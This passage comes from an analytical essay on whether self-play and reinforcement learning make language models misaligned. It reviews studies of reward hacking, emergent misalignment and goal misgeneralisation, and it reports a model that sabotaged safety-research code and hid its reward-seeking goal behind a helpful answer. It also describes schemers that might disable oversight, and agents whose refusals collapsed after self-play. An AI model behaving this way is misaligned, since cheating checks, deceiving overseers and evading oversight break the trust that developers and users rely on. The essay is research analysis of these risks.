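After the model learned to cheat on tests, it also misbehaved in ways unrelated to passing them. Evans told Qureshi that when Anthropic let the model help with real safety-research code, it tried to sabotage the work. When asked about its goals, the model reasoned privately that it really wanted as much reward as possible, but answered that it wanted to be helpful and harmless.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with openly available models. Their models also learned to hack, but broad misalignment appeared only sometimes. One of the worst, a 7-billion-parameter model called Olmo, had an overall misalignment score of 12.8 per cent. Most of that came from a test of whether it would frame a colleague, which it did 65 per cent of the time. It gave misaligned answers to Betley's questions only 2.5 per cent of the time. In two of the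 four models, the invented documents raised the misalignment score before RL began, so reading about cheating may explain part of the effect.

Yudelson and Ivanov left the documents out in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a wide range of coding tasks with flawed scoring and let the models find the flaws themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. Both models also cheated more in some settings they had never seen, but their scores on Anthropic's misalignment tests stayed close to zero. The models are not simply immune, since both become broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples.

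Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks rather than a new character. In a comment under *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a researcher on a related OpenAI study similarly reported that the OpenAI team had found no case in which a model took on a misaligned persona while reasoning its way to a misaligned action.

A self-play loop resembles the RL-only experiment more than Anthropic's, because nobody gives the model documents about cheating. We might therefore expect a model that learns to fool its Python checker to cheat habitually at coding but rarely at anything else. The persona account can explain this, since many decent people would exploit a broken quiz. It can also explain Anthropic's result if the documents taught the model to associate hacking with malice, as Yudelson and Ivanov think possible. But although the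 account fits both results after the fact, it does little to predict the next one unless someone first measures what the model associates with the behaviour.

### Changing what the behaviour implies

If training works by showing the model what sort of character it is, then training on the same response in a different context should teach it something different. Marks and colleagues compare a child praised for bullying, who becomes a bully, with a child praised for playing a bully in a school play, who becomes a better actor.

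Inoculation prompting applies this idea to models. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits when trained without a special prompt. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Tan and colleagues then added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, and removed it for testing. Misalignment dropped sharply with all three datasets, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

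A prompt that described the flaws in the code protected the model, but a very similar prompt that omitted them did not. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper by Wichers and colleagues with the same main title, adds that prompts work better if they draw out more of the bad behaviour before training.

These results fit the persona account but could also be explained without it. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. This could happen in a model that doesn't represent characters at all.

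The rules of a game may act as an unplanned inoculation prompt. In self-play on Adversarial Taboo, a model is instructed to trick its opponent into saying the secret word. Because the trickery follows instructions, both explanations predict that the habit will spread less than it would from a task that looks like an ordinary conversation.

This protection is incomplete, though. Tan and colleagues found that prompts such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in their inoculated models. Evans told Qureshi about a similar problem in a model his team had trained on normal recipes mixed with poisonous seafood recipes. When asked how to make money quickly, the model gave sensible advice, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Prompts that gave an innocent reason for bad training behaviour also left some misalignment,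 which appeared when a question resembled the training context. A model trained through competitive self-play could therefore be honest in conversation but still exploit people in situations that resemble a contest, such as when it bargains or bids on someone's behalf.

### Bending the character out of shape

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a less stable Assistant. In the scenario, alignment training produces a helpful, harmless and honest identity, but a much larger amount of RL on long practical tasks, which the scenario calls agency training, then distorts it. The model may still value honesty but define it more loosely, so that a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie. Or it may give honesty less weight relative to other traits, so that lying becomes acceptable when a task requires it.

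A model can also come to pursue useful subgoals for their own sake. At first it might gather resources or flatter people because doing so helps it be a good assistant. Reasoning through that justification each time uses computation and occasionally interferes with the behavior, so training gradually removes the reasoning and leaves the habit. The model then seeks resources whether or not they help anyone.

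Competitive self-play looks like an efficient way to turn useful strategies into goals. Hiding information from a rival and building up a reserve help in a great many games, and over millions of rounds a model could keep doing both regardless of why it started. A model that bluffs for reward might also come to think that honesty doesn't apply to opponents, and later that anyone with different interests is an opponent. On this account, unlike the persona account, a clear set of rules gives only limited protection, and the model could even use the rules to excuse its behavior.

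The distortions described in *AI 2027* are forecasts, not experimental findings. The scenario is also closer to the persona account than it first appears. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, discussed the two with Marks after the Anthropic essay came out. Marks asked whether the goals in the scenario belonged to the Assistant or to some other agent inside the model. Kokotajlo answered that they belonged to the Assistant throughout, but that heavy RL would make it less and less like any character from pretraining. Marks compared this to the forelimbs of mammals, which differ greatly but descend from the same ancestral limb, and Kokotajlo agreed. The remaining difference between them is mostly over how far RL will take the character from its origins.

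### Growing past the human examples

Bostock (2026), in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, accepts the persona account as roughly true but argues that it fails for superintelligence. Pretraining text contains no examples of real superintelligent AI, so a model that RL makes superintelligent has to extrapolate how its character would behave. RL on programming and mathematics would also change the model's values, and Bostock sees no reason to expect the result to match the values people would reach through reflection and experience if they became much wiser.

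In Bostock's example, a robot running Claude is trying to make coffee, and a baby is in the way. A friendly character affects the plan at two steps, because the model is unlikely to generate the option of kicking the baby aside and would reject it if it did. RL improves both steps, but it optimizes them for getting tasks right. Once the options involve things no human has ever thought about, there may be no fact about what the friendly character would choose.

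Commenters objected that a model's traits persist, and that it doesn't one day notice it is superintelligent and start guessing how such a being would act. One expected the motives that post-training had strengthened to last, whether good or bad, so a model that turned on people would have been misaligned all along. Another pointed out that humans who enhanced their own intelligence would also have no example to follow.

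A third reply is that RL reinforces answers the model has already produced, so it can only select among things the existing character might occasionally do. This does limit each step. Picking the best of eight attempts provides at most three bits of selection (8 = 2³). But a thousand such choices could provide up to 3,000 bits, and self-play can continue for as long as the developer pays for it.

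Self-play is also the obvious way to go beyond human examples, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. But Bostock's argument depends on the model facing choices that its human examples leave open, not just on superhuman skill, and a loop of short Python puzzles contains very few such choices. The concern applies more to self-play in rich simulated worlds, where a model might have to decide how to treat other agents in situations that nobody has written about.

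### Selection by behaviour

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives an account that doesn't rely on characters. It starts with cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a model that influence what it does. RL strengthens the patterns that produce high-scoring actions, so we should expect a trained model to contain patterns whose effects caused training to keep them.

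The essay describes three kinds of motive that would do equally well under this pressure. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or influence over the model's later behaviour, for its own sake. A schemer has a longer-term goal, such as power, and scores well in training so that it survives to pursue that goal. A kludge is a bundle of narrower aims, such as passing test cases and pleasing the judge, that together earn top scores. The motives the developers intended are usually less fit than any of these, because real scoring rules sometimes reward things the developers didn't want.

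This is the same problem we met in game theory, where many goals produce identical play. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, stresses that different motives lead to different behavior after training, when a schemer might disable oversight and a kludge would probably carry on much as before. The first essay uses what it calls implicit priors to judge which motives are more likely. For example, kludges may be faster to run, while general motives may be simpler to store. Pretraining is another prior, but the essay predicts that its influence will fade as selection gets stronger.

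Variety in the training tasks also matters. A model that meets only a few scoring rules can do well with a few habits, but those habits would not help in a new game, where a general drive to score well would still work. The Absolute Zero Reasoner has three kinds of puzzle and one Python checker, so the account predicts a kludge of habits. Self-play across hundreds of different games should favour a more general drive, which would be more dangerous if it were the wrong one. Yudelson and Ivanov considered almost the opposite idea, that a few repeated hacks might teach a model "I am a reward hacker", while a great variety might teach it separate tricks. They call this somewhat post hoc, but a developer who wants to make self-play safer by adding games would need to know which idea is right.

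The account is weakest when earlier learning determines later learning. If a model gets caught at one trick early in training, it may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. The Redwood essay acknowledges that its method won't help much if such accidents dominate. They may well dominate in self-play, because a pattern that affects which puzzles the proposer writes also affects which patterns the next round rewards.

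### Losing the ability to hold a character

In the accounts so far, the model is good at playing whatever character it ends up with. Costa and Vicente suggest that bad training can also damage its ability to keep characters distinct, which they call persona-model collapse. They asked models to play 100 people, including a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and to answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. Each character answered each question ten times, which gave about 30,000 answers for each version of each model.

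Training on insecure code made the characters cruder and less consistent. GPT-4o originally gave the most extreme ratings, 0 or 5, in 19 per cent of its answers, but this rose to 73 per cent after insecure code and 48 per cent after secure code. Across the four families, a measure of how steadily a character answered the same question fell by an average of 75 per cent after insecure code and 60 per cent after secure code, so most of the inconsistency came from fine-tuning of any kind.

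A simple switch to an evil character doesn't explain the whole pattern. When Costa and Vicente asked the original models to play toxic characters, the models rated care and fairness low. Most of the insecure versions, which were given no character to play, rated nearly everything high.

Costa and Vicente also looked inside one model, Qwen3, and found that its insecure version represented different characters along fewer independent directions, mainly in the last layers. I would probably put less weight on this than on the GPT-4o results.

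Training on either secure or insecure code badly damaged Qwen3. Its coherence score on open-ended questions fell from 98.8 out of 100 to 45.6 after the secure code and 51.2 after the insecure code, whereas GPT-4o's stayed above 95 in both cases.

Costa and Vicente used supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples, so their numbers may not apply to self-play. If self-play has a similar effect, a model's default character could become unstable, and that instability could make it behave badly even if it hasn't acquired a bad goal. Researchers would then learn very little from a single personality test and would have to ask the same question many times.

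### Where the accounts part

The accounts differ on whether a model's role in a game is evidence about its character. A direct test would train three copies of one model on the same bluffing game with the same rewards, using a prompt that permits bluffing for one copy, doesn't mention it for another, and forbids it for the third. The persona account predicts that the copy with permission will stay the most honest outside the game and the copy that bluffed despite the ban will become the least honest. If distortion matters more, all three should drift during training, with much smaller differences between them.

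Yudelson and Ivanov ran something close to the last condition. They told a model that reward hacking was evil but kept rewarding it for hacking. The model briefly stopped hacking, then resumed, and its results on the misalignment tests barely changed. This counts somewhat against the persona account, but the model had already learned to hack when they added the warning, and the warning never appeared in its reasoning. A fair test would include the warning from the start of training.

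We could also ask the three copies to judge other people's honesty. A model that has taken on a liar's character should still recognise a lie. A model whose concept of honesty has shifted should start to excuse statements it used to call lies. If a model's characters have collapsed, its judgments should become more extreme and vary from one attempt to the next.

The other disagreement is about whether pretraining still limits what a model becomes once RL dominates its training. AI Futures Project calls pretraining "a minority influence" on a finished model's alignment. Marks and colleagues are less sure. They note that networks trained from scratch by RL, such as those that play Go, become capable agents with no human characters to draw on, so agency outside any persona is clearly possible. In a language model, this agency might be a simple router that picks whichever character scores best.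 After self-play, such a model could switch to a ruthless character whenever it saw signs that it was being scored, while the Assistant that people normally talk to stayed the same. But they also say that developers scaled up post-training substantially in 2025, and that they did not notice the persona account predicting behaviour any less well afterwards.

There is some evidence that the text a model is pretrained on affects its later behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. According to Marks and colleagues, more text about badly behaved AI led to worse behaviour, even after post-training, and more text about well-behaved AI led to better behaviour. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues in response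 that such effects usually occur only when the text is very prominent and there is little later training against them. It cites a case where reward hacking fell steeply after any post-training that dealt with the model's behaviour.

To test this for self-play, researchers could put two of these models, one from each kind of text, through the same long self-play run. The gap in their behaviour should last if pretraining still sets limits, but if selection overrides pretraining, it should shrink from checkpoint to checkpoint until the two are equally honest or equally ruthless. A lasting gap would support the persona account without quite proving it, because the models might also stay different if they had tried different things early in the run.

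Behaviour alone may not be enough to decide between these accounts, as *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* argues, so researchers would also need to examine changes inside the models. If self-play mainly strengthens features that already existed after pretraining, as training on bad advice did in GPT-4o, it selects among familiar characters. Human characters are a poor guide to what the model will do next if the new behaviour depends on features the pretrained model lacked.

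## Evidence from agents trained from scratch in simulated games

Like the small models that learned to predict bytes without any human text, agents trained from scratch in simulated games have no inherited character. But they also move around, compete and share resources, so researchers can watch how competition and generated tasks affect their behaviour, at least in very simple worlds.

### Hide-and-seek

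*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with boxes, ramps and walls. Each side had one to three players, all running the same policy. Hiders scored 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers scored the opposite. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but they got no reward for doing so.

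At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders began pushing boxes together and locking them to make shelters. About 75 million rounds later, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and within another 10 million the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million rounds in total, seekers started moving a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. This "surfing" worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't on the ground, and a box they were gripping moved with them. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

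The surfing shows that competition can turn a quirk of the rules into a strategy, and we should expect self-play to do the same with a flawed answer checker. It doesn't show a change of goal, since surfing served the same end as chasing. It's harder to tell whether the hiders came to pursue shelter for its own sake. Shelters nearly always helped during training, so a hider that builds to stay hidden and one that builds out of habit would look alike. Putting a hider in an arena with no seekers might tell them apart. The researchers' follow-up tests instead measured skills such as navigation and construction, where the hide-and-seek training gave a modest advantage.

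### Scarcity and aggression

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind studied games in which players' interests partly overlap. Their agents had separate networks, so this was AI-versus-AI training but not strictly self-play. In a game called Gathering, two agents earned a point for each apple they picked up. Either could also fire a beam that removed its rival from the game for a while after two hits, but firing earned no points directly.

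The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce or hit agents stayed out for a long time, and much less where apples were plentiful. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, neither agent had a reason to remove the other.

Leibo and colleagues called such games sequential social dilemmas because cooperation in them is a way of playing over many moves rather than a single choice. To test whether Gathering was a social dilemma, they matched peaceful and aggressive policies against each other and put the average scores in a two-by-two table. When the scores formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma.

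The payoffs weren't enough to predict behaviour, though. Larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering, where hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents hunted prey and earned more if both were close by at the capture. Larger networks cooperated more in this game, because hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. Both games contained prisoner's dilemmas, so the difference came from which strategy was harder to carry out. This difficulty probably matters less for a language model, which has already been trained on text about how to cooperate and how to cheat.

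The agents from scarce worlds may simply have learned what earns reward when apples are scarce, rather than a general disposition to aggression. Their firing rates were measured in the same conditions they had trained in. A better test would move them to a world with plenty of apples, or give them unfamiliar partners. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that Melting Pot, a later set of such games, tests behaviour with new partners. SocialJax's own set of games makes these experiments faster to run.

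### The right skills and the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested their trained agents in new conditions. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

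The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but pursued the wrong goal. The reward was correct throughout, since it was given for reaching the coin. But in training, going right had earned the same reward as reaching the coin, and the agent learned the goal that was apparently easier to learn.

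Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin at varying positions within only the last fifth of the level could still find it anywhere at test time.

A related game, Keys and Chests, shows how an agent can come to treat a means as an end. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it always made sense to pick up a key. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward. *AI 2027* predicts something like this for language models that learn to gather resources.

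These agents trained alone, without opponents or self-made tasks, but the problem arises whenever training doesn't distinguish between two goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this. If two goals call for the same best actions in every training situation but very different ones elsewhere, a training method that guarantees only that the agent will be capable may produce an agent with the wrong goal. The proof doesn't establish how often this will happen, which depends on what is easy for the network to learn.

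### Choosing levels by regret

Varying the coin's position works if somebody has already noticed that position matters. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, looked for a method that would find the revealing levels without being told what the wrong goal was. They let an adversary choose the training levels, aiming for those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. This shortfall is called regret. If *V*(π, θ) is the average score of policy π on level θ, the regret is

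*G*(π, θ) = max over π′ of *V*(π′, θ) − *V*(π, θ).

Suppose a mouse scores 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99 of every 100 training levels. A mouse that always runs to that corner averages 0.99, and one that goes to the cheese averages 1. If training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible score, it could produce either mouse. If the cheese is never in that corner after training, the mouse that always runs there scores 0.

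If the adversary chooses the levels, it picks only those where the cheese isn't in the corner, because a mouse that always runs to the corner has a regret of 1 on those levels and 0 on the others. To get its worst-case regret down to 0.02, the mouse must reach the cheese at least 98 per cent of the time, wherever the cheese is.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both parts of this in general. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and let α be the share of training levels on which pursuing the wrong goal can lower the agent's score by at least a fixed amount *C*. If α is no larger than the training tolerance ε, some policy passes training and still pursues the wrong goal perfectly afterwards. If levels where the wrong goal can do this make up a share β of the levels the policy meets later, its average score across all those later levels falls short of the best possible by more than β*C*.

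By contrast, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable will score within ε of the best possible on every mix of levels. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε on every level, and so on any mix.

The guarantee has demanding conditions:

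- The adversary must be able to choose any level the agent might meet later, and it must find the worst ones. If it falls slightly short, the guarantee weakens by a corresponding amount.
- The reward must be right even on rare, strange levels.
- Training must actually get close to the minimum, which nobody can promise for a neural network.
- If the agent can't see everything relevant about the level, the guarantee can become much weaker.

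The theorem is also about scores, so it rules out only behaviour that does badly by the intended goal on the available levels. It would not rule out a mouse with some other goal that always led it to the cheese because, as in game theory, different goals can produce the same play.

### What happened in the mazes

The researchers tested the idea in three maze games. In one the cheese was usually in the corner, in another it was usually on a dish, and the third was a version of Keys and Chests. They compared selecting training levels at random with two regret-based methods. The first stored the levels with the highest estimated regret and trained the agent on them. The second, ACCEL, also made small random changes to stored levels, so it could turn one useful level into many.

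Neither adversary was a copy of the agent or a neural network, so the experiment tests how chosen tasks affect an agent without the complication of an agent that also learns to set them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured average scores on levels where the two goals conflict, and report roughly how common those levels had to be in the underlying training mix before agents learned the intended goal. With random selection, they had to make up about 10 per cent of the mix in the cheese-in-the-corner game and Keys and Chests, and about 1 per cent in the dish game. In the corner game, every regret-based method succeeded at 1 per cent, and some with less. The best combination, ACCEL with exact knowledge of the highest possible score, performed well in all three games even when the goals conflicted in only one level in 100,000.

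When revealing levels were very rare in the dish game, random selection did worse even after 1.5 billion training steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than random selection because it underestimated the best possible score on some levels. ACCEL usually has to estimate that score, and it used the highest score the agent had ever achieved on the level. Agents rarely got a high score by luck on the levels with few chests, so those levels seemed to have little regret. Some agents trained on the corner game also missed the cheese in certain positions, even though they found it elsewhere.

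In the dish experiment, the researchers made the wrong goal unusually easy to learn by encoding the dish's position six times in what the agent saw and the cheese's only once. When they encoded each once, random selection also worked fairly well. The experiment shows that regret-based selection can overcome a strong pull towards the wrong goal, but it doesn't measure how strong that pull normally is.

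When the training mix contained no revealing levels, the regret-based methods had none to find, but ACCEL still succeeded if its edits could move the cheese. This is encouraging for self-play, because a proposer that writes its own programs can create situations its designers never supplied.

### Regret compared with difficulty

An adversary trained to lower the agent's score is much less useful than one trained to raise its regret. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried the first kind in the corner game, about 80 per cent of its stored levels had cheese that the mouse couldn't reach, and the agents didn't learn to handle even ordinary levels. A regret-based adversary avoids this problem because regret is zero on levels where success is impossible.

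Absolute Zero deals with impossible tasks by giving its proposer no reward when every attempt fails. The table applies Absolute Zero's reward rule to the mouse, assuming eight attempts at each level.

| Level | Mouse's success rate | Best possible | Regret | Absolute Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, mouse never reaches it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
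| Cheese elsewhere, mouse reaches it once | 0.125 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Cheese behind solid walls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lever that releases cheese a quarter of the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |

Absolute Zero's reward equals regret when a perfect solver would always succeed and the current one sometimes does. Most of its puzzles are like this, since the Python program has already produced a right answer and the ban on random programs keeps out levers. The two rules differ in the second row, where the current solver always fails but a perfect one would succeed, and this case matters most for goals. A mouse that has fully learned to run to the corner never gets the cheese elsewhere, so Absolute Zero's rule would give no reward for the levels that could correct it. The rule has a practical basis, because a solver that always fails has no successful attempt to learn from. Using regret doesn't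 remove that difficulty, since the mouse would still have to find the cheese by accident at least once.

A proposer can instead be rewarded for tasks of medium difficulty, with a success rate near one half. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) warns that such a proposer often writes ill-posed or unsolvable tasks that only seem difficult, so its method rewards only tasks that pass a quality check.

Regret usually can't be calculated exactly because that requires knowing the best possible policy. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) therefore chooses levels that the agent sometimes solves but hasn't mastered. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) still use regret. They report that existing estimates miss challenging levels and propose one that finds more of them.

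*SPADE* uses regret to train language models. One model writes a task and a hint, then attempts the task with and without the hint. Its reward for writing the task is the amount the hint raises its score. An impossible task earns nothing because the hint doesn't help. In principle, though, the model could write a guessing game and put the answer in the hint, which would earn a large reward for a task that teaches nothing.

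Even exact regret has a version of this problem. Suppose cheese is behind one of four identical doors and the mouse may open only one. Wherever the cheese is, some policy opens that door and scores 1, but the mouse can't tell which door to choose and averages 0.25. Its regret stays at 0.75 however long it trains. Beukman, Coward and colleagues point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that an adversary can keep choosing such levels and stop offering others where the agent could still improve.

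### Earlier goals persist

Each agent discussed so far had one intended goal throughout training. In self-play the tasks keep changing, so it matters whether a later goal replaces an earlier one. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in mazes, without self-play, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach an object such as a red cross, then trained copies of some of those agents to reach a second object. They then offered each agent pairs of objects to see which it chose.

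The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, given that they had never had to choose between rewarded objects during training. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects the agent would prefer in about 90 per cent of pairs held back for testing. After the second round of training, the agents still placed some value on features of the first goal, even when the second goal lacked them.

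A simplified version of Brown and Young's model shows why. Suppose an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training stops once the goal's value reaches 6. Starting from zero, training on a red cross gives red 3 and cross 3. If the next goal is a red ring, red already supplies 3 of the 6 points, so red and ring gain only 1.5 each, leaving ring at 1.5 and cross at 3. The agent would therefore choose a black cross over a black ring, even though it was trained on the ring more recently.

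In the full model, the network can also learn some features faster than others. After Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one round of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two rounds. But a version that ignored the order of training predicted them almost as well, so order seems to have had a fairly small effect overall. Which features matter most may also depend on the setup. Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time.

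### What carries over to language models

Language models can also be trained on tasks where two goals earn the same reward, such as passing the tests and solving the problem. If the rewards always match, having the model set itself more puzzles won't determine which goal it learns. The game results probably don't predict which one that will be. The CoinRun agent started with no knowledge of what coins are for, while a language model can read an instruction to collect coins and has been trained on many examples of people following such instructions. Brown and Young's results suggest that these earlier tendencies could survive later training, but results from coloured shapes in a maze are weak evidence about an assistant's values.

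Regret-based selection also needs a score that differs depending on which goal the agent pursues. In the mazes, the reward was always based on the cheese's actual location. But if a language model learns to fool its Python checker, it gets full marks for cheating, so measured regret is zero and the adversary isn't rewarded for choosing that puzzle again. Better task selection therefore can't fix a bad checker. For qualities such as honesty, there is often no reliable score, let alone a known best possible score.

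Another difficulty is that the theorem covers only situations the adversary can create, and a capable language model, unlike the mouse, may notice differences between training and real use. The adversary could imitate real use more closely, but any difference the model could still notice would let it behave well in training and pursue another goal afterwards.

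## Language models tested before and after self-play

A language model starts self-play with habits it has already learned from human text, so researchers can test it before and after training to see what changed. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) did this with models that other teams had trained and released, to find out whether AI systems become less safe as they improve themselves, which they call misevolution.

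The tests covered three training methods, and only Absolute Zero, in which a model writes and solves Python puzzles, is clearly self-play. AgentGen generates simulated environments, writes planning tasks for them and trains an agent on the results. SEAgent learns to operate a computer while a separate curriculum generator gives it harder and harder tasks.

### More harmful answers

Shao and colleagues tested four Absolute Zero models, and the Qwen2.5 models they started from, on up to four sets of harmful requests. HarmBench has 400 requests, HEx-PHI has 300 and SALAD-Bench has about 21,300. Only the coding models took RedCode-Gen, which has 160 requests for malware. The first three results columns show the percentage of safe answers before and after self-play, and the last shows the percentage of requests the model clearly refused.

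| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| 14B base | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| 7B coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| 14B coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell. Some falls are small enough to be noise on their own, such as the 7B base model's eight extra harmful answers on HEx-PHI, but the smallest fall on SALAD-Bench means more than 1,200 extra unsafe answers. Each row describes only one training run, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

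In the first three columns, an answer can count as safe without being a refusal. A muddled answer that would be no use to a criminal probably counts as safe, so some of the decline could come from self-play making models better at answering questions. This explanation works less well for RedCode-Gen, where irrelevant or broken code doesn't count as a refusal. The 7B coding model refused 50 of the 160 malware requests before self-play and one afterwards.

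That collapse in refusals may overstate how much the model changed. Shao and colleagues recorded the model's most likely answer, or something very close to it. If refusing was slightly more likely than complying before training and slightly less likely afterwards, this method would record a switch from refusing to complying. The results show that the most likely answer changed on nearly every request the model used to refuse, but not how likely that answer was before or after training.

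To see when the change happened, Shao and colleagues trained the two 7B models with Absolute Zero themselves for 200 steps and repeated the HarmBench test every 10 steps. Safety gradually declined in both models. This looks different from the circling that game theory predicts for some competitive games, although the smoothed trend lines could hide swings between neighbouring checkpoints. A developer who stopped training earlier would probably have released a somewhat safer model.

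The loss also spread well beyond the training tasks. The models had practised only on Python puzzles, in a format that asks for reasoning and then an answer. Shao and colleagues found the loss when they tested the models on requests about crime and violence, using Qwen's ordinary chat format and an instruction to be a helpful assistant.

AgentGen's safety score also fell on a test of 2,000 situations in which an agent might do harm. SEAgent completed unsafe actions in 39.5 per cent of cases before training and 55.3 per cent after. Its rate rose from 18.2 to 71.4 per cent in cases involving phishing websites, but fell from 44.4 to 12.5 per cent in those involving reCAPTCHA checks. These breakdowns are rough because the researchers tested SEAgent on only 140 cases across ten scenarios.

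SEAgent's totals are also hard to interpret because an agent that is bad at using a computer can do little harm with one, and training raised its success rate on ordinary tasks in the word processor Writer from 4.4 to 31.8 per cent. Shao and colleagues partly address this by also having GPT-4o judge whether the agent intended to do something unsafe. The agent got worse on this measure too in most scenarios. In one example, a user wanted to hide a horrific picture in a normal video to frighten people on social media. The agent refused this kind of request before training, but afterwards it opened an image editor and began the task.

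### What the models had to lose

Shao and colleagues conclude that self-training can compromise a model's "inherent safety alignment". The phrase is slightly odd for the Absolute Zero models, because they started from base models, which lack the post-training that normally teaches refusals. They gave unsafe answers to 29.5 to 35.2 per cent of HarmBench requests before self-play began, rising to 36 per cent for the 7B base model.

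*Base LLMs refuse too* reports that the base models it tested refused 48 per cent of harmful requests on average, compared with 90 per cent for the chat versions. Both kinds of model refused only 3 per cent of harmless requests, so the base models were distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. In two model families, an older Qwen and Google's Gemma 2, chat training seemed to strengthen a refusal mechanism the base models already had.

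A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that neither model family learned from unfiltered web text, which may explain the refusals. Another suggested that a base model refuses because assistants in its training text often do, and that it would predict fewer refusals from a "henchman". If so, the Absolute Zero models lost a tendency to refuse that came from their training text and that nobody had deliberately reinforced. Such a tendency might be easier to lose than one that a developer had trained for months.

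The other two methods started from models with more trained behavior that could be changed. AgentGen began with the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 70B, which had gone through post-training, and SEAgent's starting model already refused some harmful instructions. But these methods only resemble self-play, so the best evidence about self-play itself comes from models with little safety training. None of this evidence shows how a long run of Absolute Zero would affect a finished assistant with a settled character.

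### Imitation did more damage

Shao and colleagues looked for the cause in the 7B coding model. They examined the puzzles and solutions it had produced during self-play and found ordinary coding tasks with nothing harmful in them. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train the original model on every puzzle the model had solved correctly during self-play, along with its solution.

The original model gave safe answers to 70.5 per cent of the 400 HarmBench requests. The version trained by self-play with RL gave safe answers to 63.5 per cent (28 more unsafe answers than the original), and the version trained to imitate the self-play data did so for 52.25 per cent (73 more).

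Shao and colleagues infer that "optimization pressure might be a primary root cause". I don't think the experiment supports this very well. Fine-tuning removed the rewards, including the proposer's reward for hard puzzles, and the damage more than doubled. If optimisation pressure means pressure to earn reward, the result counts against their inference. If it means any training that pushes a model to do a task well, both versions had it, so comparing them can't show what difference it makes.

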